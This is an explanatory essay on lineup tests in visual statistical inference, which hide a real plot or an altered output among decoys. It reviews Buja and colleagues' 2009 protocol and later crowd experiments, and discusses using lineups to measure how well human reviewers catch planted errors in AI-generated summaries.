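# Lineup tests of human oversight: hiding a suspect AI output among decoys

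## Finding one odd item among decoys

A lineup test measures whether people can tell one item apart from similar ones. An experimenter hides the item of interest among others that came from a known, ordinary process, puts them in random order, and asks someone who does not know which is which to pick the one that differs most. If people pick the hidden item more often than they would by guessing, it differs from the rest in some way they can perceive. Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed the method for data plots in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009) and named it after the police lineup. Food scientists use a similar test to check whether people can taste a change in a recipe.

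The lineup design may also suit the supervision of AI systems. Much of that supervision consists of people reading a system's output, which protects people only if the readers notice when something is wrong. A lineup can measure how often readers notice, compared with the known rate of lucky guesses. It is less clear whether the measurement applies to everyday work.

### Ten summaries, one altered

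Suppose an AI system writes ten summaries of the same accident report. They differ a little in wording and in what they leave out, but all ten are sound. An experimenter changes "three workers" to "five workers" in one of them, shuffles the ten and asks a reviewer which summary is the most different.

Alterations like this are easy to produce. For *PrefixNLI* (2025), a study of detecting factual errors in generated text, researchers told a language model to write short summaries containing a "subtle and believable" falsehood, which in one version was a misstated minor detail such as a date or a count. Such errors also matter in legal work. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) covers summaries of sworn pre-trial testimony, in which human checkers have to find omissions and unsupported claims.

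The ten summaries are a lineup. The altered one is the target, the other nine are decoys, and the reviewer is the judge. The chance rate is how often a judge who sees no difference and guesses at random will pick the target. It is 1/*m* for a lineup of *m* items, so here it is 10%. The detection rate is the share of targets that judges pick. If twenty reviewers each judge such a lineup and five pick the altered summary, the detection rate is 25%.

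Some of those five probably guessed. If a share *k* of reviewers notice the alteration and everyone else picks at random, the expected detection rate is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

With ten summaries and a detection rate of 25%, *k* is about 0.17, so roughly one reviewer in six noticed the change. The correction assumes that reviewers who notice nothing pick each of the ten summaries equally often, but they often do not.

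The false-alarm rate is the share of normal items, or of lineups without a target, that judges flag. The ten-summary lineup measures it poorly because a reviewer who noticed nothing still has to name a summary. A wrong pick is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer would have raised an alarm unprompted. To measure false alarms properly, an experimenter has to include some lineups in which every item is normal and let judges answer "none".

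The null hypothesis is the assumption that the target came from the same process as the decoys. If it holds, nothing distinguishes the target, and a judge picks it with probability 1/*m*. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) states this for plots. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many correct picks as the experimenter observed, if the null hypothesis is true. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines it this way for a panel of judges. If one judge picks the target from ten items, the p-value is 0.1. If twenty judges each see a fresh lineup of ten, five or more would pick correctly by luck about 4% of the time, just under the 5% threshold at which researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis.

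Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the target really does differ. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) derives it by fixing the number of picks needed for rejection and then calculating the probability that a panel reaches that number. A larger panel can have much more power even if its reviewers are individually no better at spotting the error. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of picking the altered summary, a panel of twenty gets the five picks it needs about 76% of the time, and a panel of forty gets the eight it needs about 94% of the time.

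A lineup test can give a convincing p-value even when few judges find the odd item. In *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014) showed 72 people a lineup of twenty charts, one of the actual 2012 US presidential election result and nineteen of results simulated from the polls. Twelve people picked the real result, which gives a p-value of 0.0077. This is good evidence that the real chart looked different from the simulated ones, but it is no evidence that any one judge is reliable, since five out of six picked another chart.

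### What moves the detection rate

A detection rate of 25% on the altered summary has several possible explanations, and the rate alone cannot distinguish between them. The alteration may have been too slight, in which case more reviewers would have caught a summary that blamed the wrong company for the accident. The nine sound summaries may have differed so much among themselves that one wrong count did not stand out. Or the reviewers may have been careless, tired, or new to accident reports.

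Psychologists established the roles of the target and the decoys in experiments on visual search. Duncan and Humphreys (1989), in *Visual search and stimulus similarity*, found that search gets harder as the target comes to resemble the other items, and also as those other items come to resemble each other less. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2014), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read*, combined the two effects in one number for data plots. They calculated the target's average distance from the decoys, then each decoy's average distance from the other decoys, and took the difference between the target's figure and the largest of the decoys' figures:

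$$\delta = \bar{d}_{\text{target}} - \max_j \bar{d}_{\text{decoy } j}$$

A positive δ means the target stands out more than any decoy, and a negative δ means at least one decoy is more extreme than the target. Across the experiments, the detection rate rose with δ and fell as the number of decoys more extreme than the target increased. This result depended on measuring distance by what people look at. For scatterplots with a fitted line, a measure based on the line's slope and height tracked the judges' picks well, while a general-purpose measure that counted points in grid cells did badly. Choosing a suitable distance is even harder for summaries, because changing one digit hardly alters a text by most similarity measures but can still be the most serious error in it.

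Decoys also affect how strongly a set of correct picks counts as evidence. Suppose one of the ten summaries is half the length of the others, for a harmless reason. Many reviewers will choose it. If it happens to be the target, a panel looking at the same lineup will seem to have detected something, when its members were only reacting to the length. VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, worked out p-values that allow for some items drawing more attention than others. In an example from the documentation of *vinference*, a software package for lineup experiments, ten of thirty judges pick the target from twenty items. If every judge saw a different lineup, the p-value is about 0.000001. If all thirty saw the same one, and the decoys varied in interest as much as the example assumes, it is about 0.22, which is almost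 no evidence.

Then there are the judges. Majumder and colleagues modelled the probability *p* that judge *i* picks the target from lineup *j*. Without the terms for practice, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + u_i + \ell_j$$

where μ is an overall average, *u* is the ability of the judge and ℓ is the ease of the lineup. In two of the three experiments to which they fitted it, lineups varied about two and a half to three times as much as people did (comparing variances on this scale), and in the third nearly all the variation lay between lineups. A reviewer's score on a handful of lineups may therefore owe more to which lineups came up than to the reviewer.

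The term ℓ still mixes the oddness of the target with the variety of the decoys. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other fixed. Majumder and colleagues did this with plots of gene activity in soybeans, placing the same target among five sets of decoys and in five positions. For one of the two kinds of plot, one set of decoys gave lower detection rates in every target position. Since the target never changed, the decoys are the likely cause. The procedure is the right one, but the data are thin, with 222 responses spread over 50 lineups.

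A detection rate depends on how unusual the target is, how varied the decoys are and how good the judge is, so it measures one of these only if the experimenter holds the other two fixed or already knows them. Comparing two reviewers therefore requires the same lineups, and comparing two suspect summaries requires the same decoys and equally skilled judges. The wording of the question must also stay constant, because asking "which summary gets a number wrong?" instead of "which is most different?" reveals what kind of flaw to look for.

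### Testing an output and testing a reviewer

After a company updates its summarizing system, an employee might feel uneasy about the new summaries without anyone knowing whether they have changed. To find out, the company can mix one new summary with nine from the old version and ask a panel of judges to pick the odd one out. If they pick the new summary well above the chance rate, readers can distinguish it from the old ones. The company is using the judges to test the summary. Statisticians use plot lineups in the same way, and Majumder and colleagues note that scoring the individual observers is "not the goal of visual inference".

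With the altered count, the experimenter planted the error and already knows that the target differs. The lineup instead tests whether the reviewer can find the error more often than by guessing. One lineup yields only a single hit or miss, so each reviewer needs several. A reviewer who finds the planted error in four of twelve ten-item lineups has done better than luck would usually allow (p = 0.026), but has also missed eight errors.

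Food science has long used one procedure to test both products and tasters. In the triangle test, a taster gets three samples, two of one product and one of another, and must identify the odd one. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), the international standard for the test, lists among the test's uses checking whether a change in ingredients or packaging is perceptible and "selecting, training and monitoring assessors". The standard sets two conditions that are awkward for AI outputs. One is that the products must be homogeneous. Two summaries from one model vary more than two glasses from one bottle, so a judge may correctly pick a decoy as the most different item.

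A correct pick shows that an output is unusual, but someone has to check the output against the original report to learn whether it is wrong. According to ISO, the triangle test likewise determines neither the size nor the direction of a difference. The odd summary may be the best of the ten, for instance if it is the only one to mention that an inspector had warned the company a month before the accident. The other nine are normal outputs of the system, so they qualify as decoys, but they are a bad standard of accuracy because they omit the warning.

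Failures to pick the target are harder to interpret than successes. If the panel picks the new summary no more often than chance, the update may have changed nothing, the judges may have been inattentive, or the old summaries may have been too varied for any difference to show. If the same judges catch a planted error of modest size among decoys from the same source, their failure to single out the new summary is some evidence in its favor. A reviewer's miss on a planted error is also ambiguous, because the error may have been one that nobody could see. Giving the same lineup to other reviewers can check for this.

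### From the lineup to ordinary review

This matters in practice because both law and company policy increasingly rely on human oversight as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to monitor them, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and that they stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

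Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight requires people to detect errors reliably. They distinguish sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error once there is some sign of one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as signal detection, and warns that lapses of attention, weak motivation and poor training can each cause an overseer to miss signals.

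A lineup removes several difficulties of ordinary review. A reviewer at work usually has one summary to check against a long source document, with more summaries waiting, and most of them are fine. The judge in a lineup knows that exactly one of ten summaries is flawed and can compare all ten. If nine mention three workers and one mentions five, the judge can pick out the odd one without opening the source document. The judge also has to choose, so reluctance to raise an alarm cannot lower the score. Someone could therefore do very well in a lineup and still miss the same error in ordinary review.

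A lineup can also make an error harder to find. A methodical reviewer who checks every figure against the source would catch the wrong count in a single summary, but might miss it in a lineup where ten texts differ in dozens of harmless ways and time is short. A lineup score is therefore not a safe upper limit on what the same person would catch in normal work.

It is still an empirical question whether picking the odd output from a lineup predicts noticing a bad output in ordinary review, where nobody says that one is there. If the prediction is weak, people who do better in lineups also do better in ordinary review, and an employer could use lineups to choose or train reviewers. A strong prediction would mean that the rate itself carries over, so that a reviewer who finds 80% of planted errors in lineups finds about 80% of similar errors in daily work. Showing that oversight is reliable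 requires the strong version, and to test it researchers would have to measure the same reviewers, on the same kinds of error, in both settings.

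## The lineup protocol of Buja and colleagues (2009)

Statisticians plot data partly to find things they were not looking for, such as two clusters, a bend or a few stray points in a scatterplot. Ordinary significance tests do not work for such findings, because they require the analyst to decide what to measure before seeing the data. If an analyst notices two clusters in a plot and then tests whether their averages differ, the result will almost certainly be positive, since the analyst singled out the clusters for looking different. Buja and colleagues wanted a test that would stay valid for patterns people discover by looking.

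Buja and colleagues had in mind exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics. Exploratory data analysis is the open-ended search for structure in raw data, which the statistician John Tukey championed in the 1960s. In model diagnostics, an analyst fits a statistical model and then looks for structure that the model doesn't capture, usually by plotting the residuals, the differences between the data and the model's predictions. Analysts who rely on plots often read too much into them, while those who run only planned tests risk what Buja and colleagues call "missed discovery". For example, they might carefully test a model that one look at the data would have ruled out.

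Over-reading is especially likely when software has searched for the most striking view of the data. One of the 2009 examples uses gene activity data from 72 cases of leukaemia of three types. A method called projection pursuit looks for the two-dimensional view that best separates the types. With 3,571 genes and so few cases, it tends to find well-separated groups even when the disease labels are shuffled at random, so a clean separation in the real plot means little by itself. Buja and colleagues therefore compared the real plot with 19 plots made from shuffled labels, and the real one had the clearest separation. In the seminar series *Data Visualization*, Cook (2015) described the same comparison for a similar plot of gene activity in 48 wasps, where the four kinds of wasp separated no better than randomly labelled ones.

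### The plot as a test statistic

An ordinary test reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis if that number is extreme enough compared with the values it would take if the hypothesis were true. Buja and colleagues gave each part of this procedure a visual counterpart. A plot of the real data is the test statistic, plots of simulated data are the null distribution, and the person looking at them is the test. A discovery is then the rejection of a null hypothesis. Someone who sees that a histogram is lopsided has rejected the hypothesis that the data are symmetric, and someone who sees an association in a scatterplot has rejected the hypothesis that the two variables are independent.

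The difficulty is that a plot can show many things at once. Buja and colleagues imagine a list of every feature that a viewer might notice, and write $T^{(i)}(y)$ for the strength of feature $i$ in the dataset $y$. The viewer reports a feature when its strength passes some threshold $c^{(i)}$. A long list produces many false discoveries. If a viewer checks twenty unrelated features, each with a 5% chance of a false discovery, the chance of at least one is about 64%. Statisticians call this overall chance the family-wise error rate, and usually want to keep it below some level α:

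$$P\left(\text{there is an } i \text{ with } T^{(i)}(y) > c^{(i)} \mid H_0\right) \le \alpha$$

Here $H_0$ is the null hypothesis. The usual remedy is to raise the thresholds, but that requires a list of everything a person might see in a plot, and nobody can write a complete one. Some statisticians have tried, and one attempt for scatterplots includes measures of how "clumpy", "skinny" and "stringy" the points look. Buja and colleagues consider such lists worthwhile but doubt that they will ever be complete.

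Their solution does not need the list. They treat the viewer as a black box that takes in plots and reports discoveries. To find out how often the viewer reports false discoveries, an experimenter shows them plots in which there is nothing to discover. The resulting error rate covers everything the viewer might react to, because the experimenter counts every reported discovery, whatever prompted it. Viewers can explain afterwards what caught their attention, so nobody has to name the feature in advance.

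This makes the lineup an omnibus test, as *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* describes it for residual plots. Conventional tests of residuals check for specific faults, such as a curve the model missed or errors that grow with the size of the prediction, whereas a single lineup can reveal either. But a correct pick does not identify the fault. Experimenters can learn something about it by asking judges for their reasons, as Loy, Hofmann and Cook did in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*. In one of their lineups, judges who cited the spread of the lines were the most likely to have picked the real plot.

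Looking at a plot is a test only if there are null plots to compare it with. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) describes EDAgent, an automated system that draws a chart for each of its statistical findings to check whether the chart supports the finding. This check can reveal that a few extreme values produced a result, but the paper classes it as weaker than a lineup, which compares the plot with a null distribution.

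### Earlier comparisons with simulated data

Buja and colleagues trace the practice of comparing real data with simulated pictures to 1954, when the astronomers and statisticians Scott, Shane and Swanson tested a model of how galaxies cluster. They checked whether galaxies placed according to the model would look anything like those on a real photographic plate. Three assistants drew the synthetic plate by hand, using printed tables of random numbers to place about 2,700 fictitious galaxies. But comparing one synthetic plate with one real plate gives only weak evidence, because someone guessing which is real would be right half the time.

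Later statisticians could simulate data far more easily. In his 1976 book on industrial experiments, Cuthbert Daniel included 40 pages of null plots so that readers could learn what randomness looks like. Davies came closest to the lineup in 2008, when he proposed that a model approximates a dataset if data simulated from it look like the real data. In his example, a boxplot of the real data looked like 19 boxplots simulated from one gamma distribution (a family of skewed distributions), but stood out among 19 simulated with one parameter changed from 1.2 to 1.4. Buja and colleagues added general methods for dealing with unknown parameters and a blind procedure that yields a valid p-value.

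### Running a lineup

The experimenter generates 19 datasets under the null hypothesis and plots each in exactly the same way as the real data. The experimenter then puts the real plot in a random position among these decoys, or null plots. A judge who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different from the rest. If the judge picks the real plot, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

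This p-value does not depend on the judge's taste. If the null hypothesis is true, all twenty plots are interchangeable, so a judge who always picks the steepest slope has the same one-in-twenty chance of choosing the real plot as a judge who always picks the largest gap. Since each judge gets only one pick, having many features to react to does not raise the chance of a false discovery. Judges do not have to know why they chose a plot. Buja and colleagues accept the answer that it "feels different", although they expect most people to give a reason.

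The argument requires the real plot to differ from the decoys only in its data. Some charts show real and simulated data in different colors. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that such a chart cannot test whether the real data are distinguishable, because the colors already distinguish them. Experimenters usually remove titles, axis labels and legends, because a judge who knows the subject might look for the pattern that theory predicts.

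With one judge and twenty plots, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. More decoys would lower the limit, but people tire of looking through them. Adding judges works better. If *K* judges decide independently, and *k* of them pick the real plot, the p-value is the probability that at least *k* would do so by guessing:

$$p = P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{K} \binom{K}{i} \left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^{i} \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{K-i}, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(K, 1/20)$$

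In a panel of five judges, one correct pick gives a p-value of 0.23, two give 0.023 and three give 0.0012. Two correct picks are significant at the 5% level in panels of two to seven judges, but not in a panel of eight.

The 2009 article prints the inequality the other way round, as P(X ≤ *k*), in both the preprint by Buja and colleagues and the journal. This must be a slip, because under that formula a panel in which every judge found the real plot would have a p-value of 1, which is no evidence. The article gives the correct value for that case, 0.05 to the power *K*. The later definition by Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, reproduced in Cook's slides, has the inequality the right way round. The binomial formula also requires the judges to be independent, so a panel that shares one set of decoys needs the correction by VanderPlas and colleagues.

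Judges can take part only once for each dataset. Someone who has seen the real plot will probably remember some of its quirks, such as a stray point in one corner. In a second lineup, that person might pick the plot because it is familiar, so the chance of a correct pick would no longer be 1/20 even if the data came from the null process. Analysts can judge a lineup of their own data if they have not yet looked at the data and software hides the position of the real plot. According to *The line-up protocol*, a manual page for the lineup software nullabor, the program puts the real data in a random position and displays that position only in encrypted form. Analysts who have already looked at the data have to recruit someone else as the judge.

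This rule is hard to follow in practice, because analysts usually plot their data before they think of testing. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* recommends that an analyst's first view of a residual plot always be inside a lineup. Buja and colleagues foresaw a related problem with Tukey's habit of removing the strongest pattern from a dataset and then examining what remained. An analyst who has studied the first plot may not be an unbiased judge of the second.

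### Making the decoys

A null hypothesis rarely specifies everything needed to simulate data. For instance, the hypothesis that some measurements follow a normal distribution does not specify their average or spread. Statisticians call these unknown quantities nuisance parameters, and Buja and colleagues list three ways of dealing with them.

The first is conditional sampling, which holds fixed the information in the data about the unknown quantities and randomizes the rest. In the simplest version, the experimenter shuffles the data. Buja and colleagues took ratings of US cities from 1984 and asked whether housing costs were related to how mild the climate was. They made each decoy by shuffling the housing costs among the cities, so every decoy has the same climates and costs as the real data but pairs them at random. If climate and cost are unrelated, the real pairing is as likely as any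 shuffled one, so the 1/20 probability is exact. The real plot showed a slight upward trend and two clusters, coastal California and the Pacific Northwest, and a judge could have picked it for either reason.

A similar method applies to the residuals of a linear model with normally distributed errors. The experimenter draws random numbers from a normal distribution, fits the same model to them and rescales the resulting residuals to match the overall size of the real ones. Buja and colleagues applied this to a model of Boston house prices, plotting the residuals in the order of the records. The real residuals moved together more than the simulated ones, apart from two large excursions. Buja and colleagues suspected that neighboring districts were next to each other in the file and shared some influence on prices that the model had left out.

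Conditional sampling is exact but works only for fairly simple hypotheses. For more complex models, experimenters can use the second method, the parametric bootstrap. They estimate the unknown quantities from the real data and then simulate decoys as if the estimates were true. Loy, Hofmann and Cook did this with exam results from 65 schools in inner London. Each plot had one line per school, relating pupils' exam scores to their reading test scores. The decoys came from a model in which schools differed in their average results but had the same underlying slope. Eleven of 73 judges picked the real plot (p = 0.017, corrected for the judges sharing one lineup), which suggests that the slopes differ too. The statisticians then made new decoys from a model with varying slopes, and none of 64 judges picked the real plot. Each judge saw only one lineup because both contained the same real plot.

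The third method, posterior predictive sampling, comes from Bayesian statistics. It draws new parameter values for each decoy and simulates a dataset from them, whereas the bootstrap uses a single estimate for every decoy. The probability of drawing particular values is proportional to how well the data and any prior knowledge support them. The decoys therefore also reflect the analyst's uncertainty about the parameters.

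Whichever method the experimenter uses, a correct pick is evidence only against the null hypothesis used to generate the decoys, and that hypothesis may not be worth rejecting. In another of the 2009 lineups, a histogram of tips from 244 restaurant parties appears among decoys drawn from a normal distribution. The real tips are skewed, with peaks at whole and half dollars, so their histogram should be easy to spot, but hardly anyone would have expected tips to follow a normal distribution. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) raises the practical problem that real data often have more structure than a simple null model, and that a single dataset may need several lineups because several null hypotheses are plausible.

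Chance also affects which decoys appear. A conventional test compares its statistic with the whole null distribution, but a lineup uses only 19 draws from it, a weakness that Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues acknowledge in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups*. Averaged over all possible sets of decoys, a single judge still has a 1/20 chance of picking the real plot by luck, but the chance of detecting a real difference depends on how extreme the 19 decoys are.

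### The Rorschach protocol

The 2009 article also introduced a companion procedure, the Rorschach protocol, named after the inkblot test. An analyst looks at a series of null plots and reports any structure in them. Since the plots contain only random variation, every report is a false discovery. An analyst who sees something in 12 of 40 null plots has an estimated false-alarm rate of 30%. The protocol therefore measures how prone a particular person is to false discoveries, which an ordinary lineup measures poorly. The lineup instead fixes the rate of false discoveries in advance, at 1/20 for one judge.

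In *Graphical inference for infovis*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) recommend the two protocols as protection against apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in random noise. To demonstrate this tendency, they printed nine histograms that supposedly showed how accurately 500 people had performed nine tasks. They had simulated all nine with every level of accuracy equally likely, yet it is easy to invent stories about them, for example that accuracy on the seventh task peaks at around 70%. Wickham and colleagues argue that people expect random data to look much smoother than it does. When a histogram has about ten observations per bar, chance alone typically makes the height of a bar vary by about 30%.

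An analyst who knows that every plot is a null plot will soon stop taking the task seriously, or will report nothing because they know that is the right answer. Either would make the measured error rate too low. Buja and colleagues therefore want the analyst to be unsure whether the real plot is in the series. A second person, the administrator, runs the session and decides how much the analyst may know about the data. The administrator should not have seen the real plot either, because people can reveal information unintentionally. To keep both people from knowing whether the real plot is present, a program can insert it with a known probability at a random point in the series. Wickham and colleagues compare this with airport X-ray scanners, which insert pictures of bags containing weapons to keep the staff alert.

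Buja and colleagues also describe an informal version, in which analysts practice on plots they know are null. This practice may teach them which accidental patterns they tend to fall for, but it gives a biased estimate of their error rate. The nullabor software produces this version unless the user changes the settings, because its source code (*R/protocols.r*) sets the default probability of including the real data to zero.

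### Share prices and wages

Two of the 2009 examples illustrate how a real pattern can escape notice in a lineup. Buja and colleagues printed both lineups for readers to try and described what they expected readers to see, so neither example provides measured detection rates.

The first uses daily returns on HSBC shares, the percentage changes in price from one day to the next. The null hypothesis is that the order of the days does not matter. Buja and colleagues made the decoys by shuffling the returns in time, which keeps every gain and loss but removes any pattern in their order. They made one lineup from the 259 trading days of 2005 and another from the 2,087 trading days between 1998 and 2005. Each lineup contains eight plots, so a single correct pick has a p-value of 0.125. If two judges both picked correctly from separate sets of decoys, the p-value would fall to 0.016.

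In the longer series, the real plot is easy to find. Large daily movements cluster in 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and the hedge fund LTCM collapsed, and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the shuffled plots, the large movements are scattered over the whole period. The real 2005 plot is much harder to find, because that year was calm and shuffling its returns changes little. Failing to find it does not show that the order of returns is irrelevant for HSBC shares, because the longer series contains strong evidence that order matters, most of it from before 2005.

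The wages example is more troublesome because the decoys contain a distraction. The data record the wages of male high-school dropouts in the US at different points in their working lives, between one and thirteen times per person. Each plot has three smoothed curves of wages against years of experience, one each for Black, White and Hispanic men. The null hypothesis is that the groups do not differ. To make a decoy, Buja and colleagues shuffled the race labels among the men but kept each man's wage records together, so the number of men in each group stayed the same.

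In the real plot, the curve for Black men flattens after about six years and never catches up with the other two, and all three curves spread apart at around ten years. Only the flattening without catching up is unusual. Nearly all the decoys also have curves that spread apart at the right-hand side, some more dramatically than the real plot. This spread is an artefact of the smoothing. Few men had that much experience, so a handful of records can pull a curve up or down. Buja and colleagues suspect that many readers will pick a decoy because its curves spread apart.

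An analyst can find the difference with a more specialized method, by shuffling the labels many times and drawing a band around all the resulting curves. The real curve for Black men drops below this band between about six and ten years of experience. The band is less likely to mislead because it shows what is normal at each level of experience, whereas a judge tends to notice whatever is largest in the whole plot. Buja and colleagues prefer the lineup because a judge can see the full shape of every shuffled curve. But in this example a lineup could easily miss a real difference, even though its decoys are a fair sample from the null hypothesis.

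To reduce the problem, they told readers to pay particular attention to parts of the plot with more data, as a trained statistician would probably do anyway. They leave open whether the error rate should account for such advice. Advice that someone writes before seeing the real plot cannot favor it over the decoys, so the chance rate stays at 1/20. But if the writer already knows where the real plot is unusual, the wording can steer judges towards it, and they may then pick it more often than chance even if the null hypothesis is true.

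### Wording, time and the individual judge

The question can also mislead judges. Buja and colleagues point out that in the wages lineup, a judge asked only for the most different plot might choose one in which the three curves nearly coincide. That plot is unlike the others, but it has the smallest difference between the groups. They also wonder whether to tell judges that the curves represent racial groups, since people bring their own assumptions about race to the task. Labeling the curves groups 1, 2 and 3 would avoid this.

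Buja and colleagues suggest recording how long each judge takes and how confident the judge feels. A quick choice may indicate a strong pattern, as with the restaurant tips, while a slow one may mean that the pattern is weak or the judge is unsure. A time limit could make the answers less reliable.

Judges also differ in training and in their state of mind on the day, and Buja and colleagues regard some subjectivity as unavoidable. They propose using the Rorschach protocol to establish a baseline for each person. Nearly everyone, however, responds strongly to gaps, inconsistent colors and anything at the edge of a plot, but may overlook a small deviation within a large pattern. Two judges who agree may therefore both be missing the same thing, and adding more judges of the same kind would not correct this.

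All of this called for experiments with many judges, and the 2009 article reports none. Buja and colleagues suggested recruiting judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A researcher could use it to collect large numbers of picks, response times, reasons and confidence ratings. The workers are not a representative sample of the population, but the researcher could ask for enough personal details to correct for some of the differences.

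## What crowd experiments with plot lineups found

Over the next five years, statisticians ran the experiments that the 2009 article had called for, showing plot lineups to more than two thousand people on Mechanical Turk. They wanted to know whether a panel of ordinary people could match a conventional test, and what makes a judge succeed or fail.

### Lineups against conventional tests

In *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) chose a problem that conventional tests already handle well. A linear model predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, and statisticians often want to know whether one of these predictors has any effect. A t-test checks this by comparing the predictor's estimated effect with the uncertainty of the estimate. In the lineup version, the decoys show data simulated from a model in which the predictor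 has no effect.

The researchers simulated the target's data too, so they knew the size of every effect and could vary it. In the first of three experiments, the predictor split the data into two groups, and judges looked for the pair of boxplots with the biggest vertical difference. In the second, they looked for the scatterplot with the steepest fitted line. In the third, they looked for the steepest slope in scatterplots without fitted lines, and the researchers had contaminated the data in a way that violated the assumptions of the t-test.

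To compare a lineup with a t-test, Majumder and colleagues needed the power of each. A single judge rejects the null hypothesis by picking the target, so the power of a lineup with one judge is the probability of that pick. The simplest estimate is the detection rate. Because judges differ in skill, the researchers fitted a logistic model with a term for each judge and used its predicted probabilities as each judge's power.

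Adding judges does not always increase power, because a larger panel may need more correct picks to reach significance. Suppose each judge has a 40% chance of finding the target among twenty plots, and the judges choose independently. One judge has a power of 40%, but a panel of two has only 16%, because one correct pick out of two is not significant, so both must find the target. Power rises to 66% with five judges and 83% with ten.

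On ordinary data, the lineups performed about as well as the conventional tests, and they had more power when the effect was large. On contaminated data, they did much better. Majumder and colleagues also suggest that some people may be "super-visual individuals" who outperform the conventional test even on the hardest lineups. That is plausible, but the best scores in any large group are partly due to luck, so these people would have to do as well on new lineups to confirm their ability.

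The judges knew from the question which feature mattered, such as the steepest slope, just as a t-test examines only one effect. The experiments therefore show that people can compare slopes and group differences by eye about as well as a formula can, which is a narrower ability than noticing something unexpected. In practice, lineups are most useful where no formula exists. According to *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Majumder and colleagues considered lineups generally unnecessary if a suitable conventional test was available.

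Some judges may have responded to other features even when they were asked a specific question. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups* includes a lineup from the second experiment in which the target's slope was not significant (p = 0.085). About 28% of judges picked the target anyway, more than five times the chance rate. The target plot was also unusual on a measure of how points were spread over a fine grid, so the judges may have noticed the arrangement of points rather than the slope.

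### Skill, background and practice

Majumder and colleagues' later study of human factors combined ten Mechanical Turk experiments, including the three above, in which 2,321 people judged 1,911 lineups. About 47% of the participants were in the United States and 42% in India. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed an easy lineup included as a check, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention.

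Judges' skill varied substantially in two of the three experiments where researchers measured it. In the one that compared types of boxplot, the fitted model gives a judge one standard deviation above average a 66% chance of finding the target on a first lineup of average difficulty, and a judge one standard deviation below average a 25% chance. In the other, which used histograms and similar plots, the chances are 39% and 10%. In the third experiment, where judges looked for the best-separated groups of colored points, the estimated difference between judges was practically zero. Skill at reading lineups may therefore depend on the kind of plot.

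Age, country and education had statistically significant effects on the detection rate, but with about 24,000 responses even a tiny effect can be significant. For a young American woman judging a lineup of average difficulty, the model gives a 34% chance of success if she has only a high school education and 38% if she has a graduate degree. The largest differences were about five percentage points for age and four for country. Lineup difficulty mattered far more. In the model, the woman with only a high school education has about a 5% chance on a lineup one standard deviation harder than average and an 83% chance on one that is one standard deviation easier.

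The education figures are also somewhat unreliable because many Indian participants called any university degree a graduate degree, as is usual in India. Men and women found the target equally often, though men took about 8% longer.

To study the effect of practice, Majumder and colleagues ran three experiments in which each person judged ten lineups of the same type in random order. People took 21% to 27% less time on the tenth lineup than on the second (the first took longer still, partly because they had to read the instructions), but they did not become consistently more accurate. In the boxplot experiment, the estimated detection rate for an average lineup was 45% on the first attempt, 54% on the ninth and 49% on the tenth. This looks more like a small gain from getting used to the task than steady learning, and the other two experiments did not show even a small gain.

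This is convenient for researchers, who can recruit judges without training them. It disappointed Majumder and colleagues as teachers, because they had hoped lineups would help students learn to read plots. But ten lineups is not much practice, and the team expected people to improve more if told whether their picks were right.

The researchers also tested whether the target's position matters. Eye-tracking had suggested that many people read a lineup from left to right and some from top to bottom, so a target in the top left corner might be easier to find. In the soybean experiment, they put the same target in five positions and found no significant difference in detection rates (p = 0.81 for one kind of plot and 0.15 for the other). Targets at the edge of the lineup were no easier or harder to find than those in the middle.

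This is weaker evidence than "no effect" suggests. With 111 people and five positions, only about 22 people saw each kind of target in any one position. If the true detection rate were 50% everywhere, chance would often produce gaps of 15 percentage points between two positions. The experiment rules out a very large advantage for one corner but could easily have missed a modest one. Placing targets at random prevents such an advantage from biasing the test, but a reviewer who gets several targets in easy positions could still score too well.

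### When the decoys are too good

The soybean experiment also shows that decoys can need careful construction. The researchers had searched all the genes for the one whose activity differed most between two varieties of the plant, or differed in one variety but not the other. Such a search finds an impressive-looking gene even in random data. They therefore made each decoy by shuffling the experimental conditions and repeating the entire search, so that every decoy showed the most striking gene that chance had produced.

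Majumder and colleagues concluded that the particular sample of decoys has a negligible effect, because only one of the ten sets made the target significantly harder to find. This conclusion seems too strong, given the small number of responses and the lower detection rates that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found in lineups with more extreme decoys.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' distance measures are meant to predict how hard a lineup will be, so that a researcher can decide how many judges to recruit. For boxplots, they compared the two groups' medians and quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data). This measure matched the judges' picks better than counting data points in grid cells, probably because people look at the boxes and a few outlying points can distort the counts.

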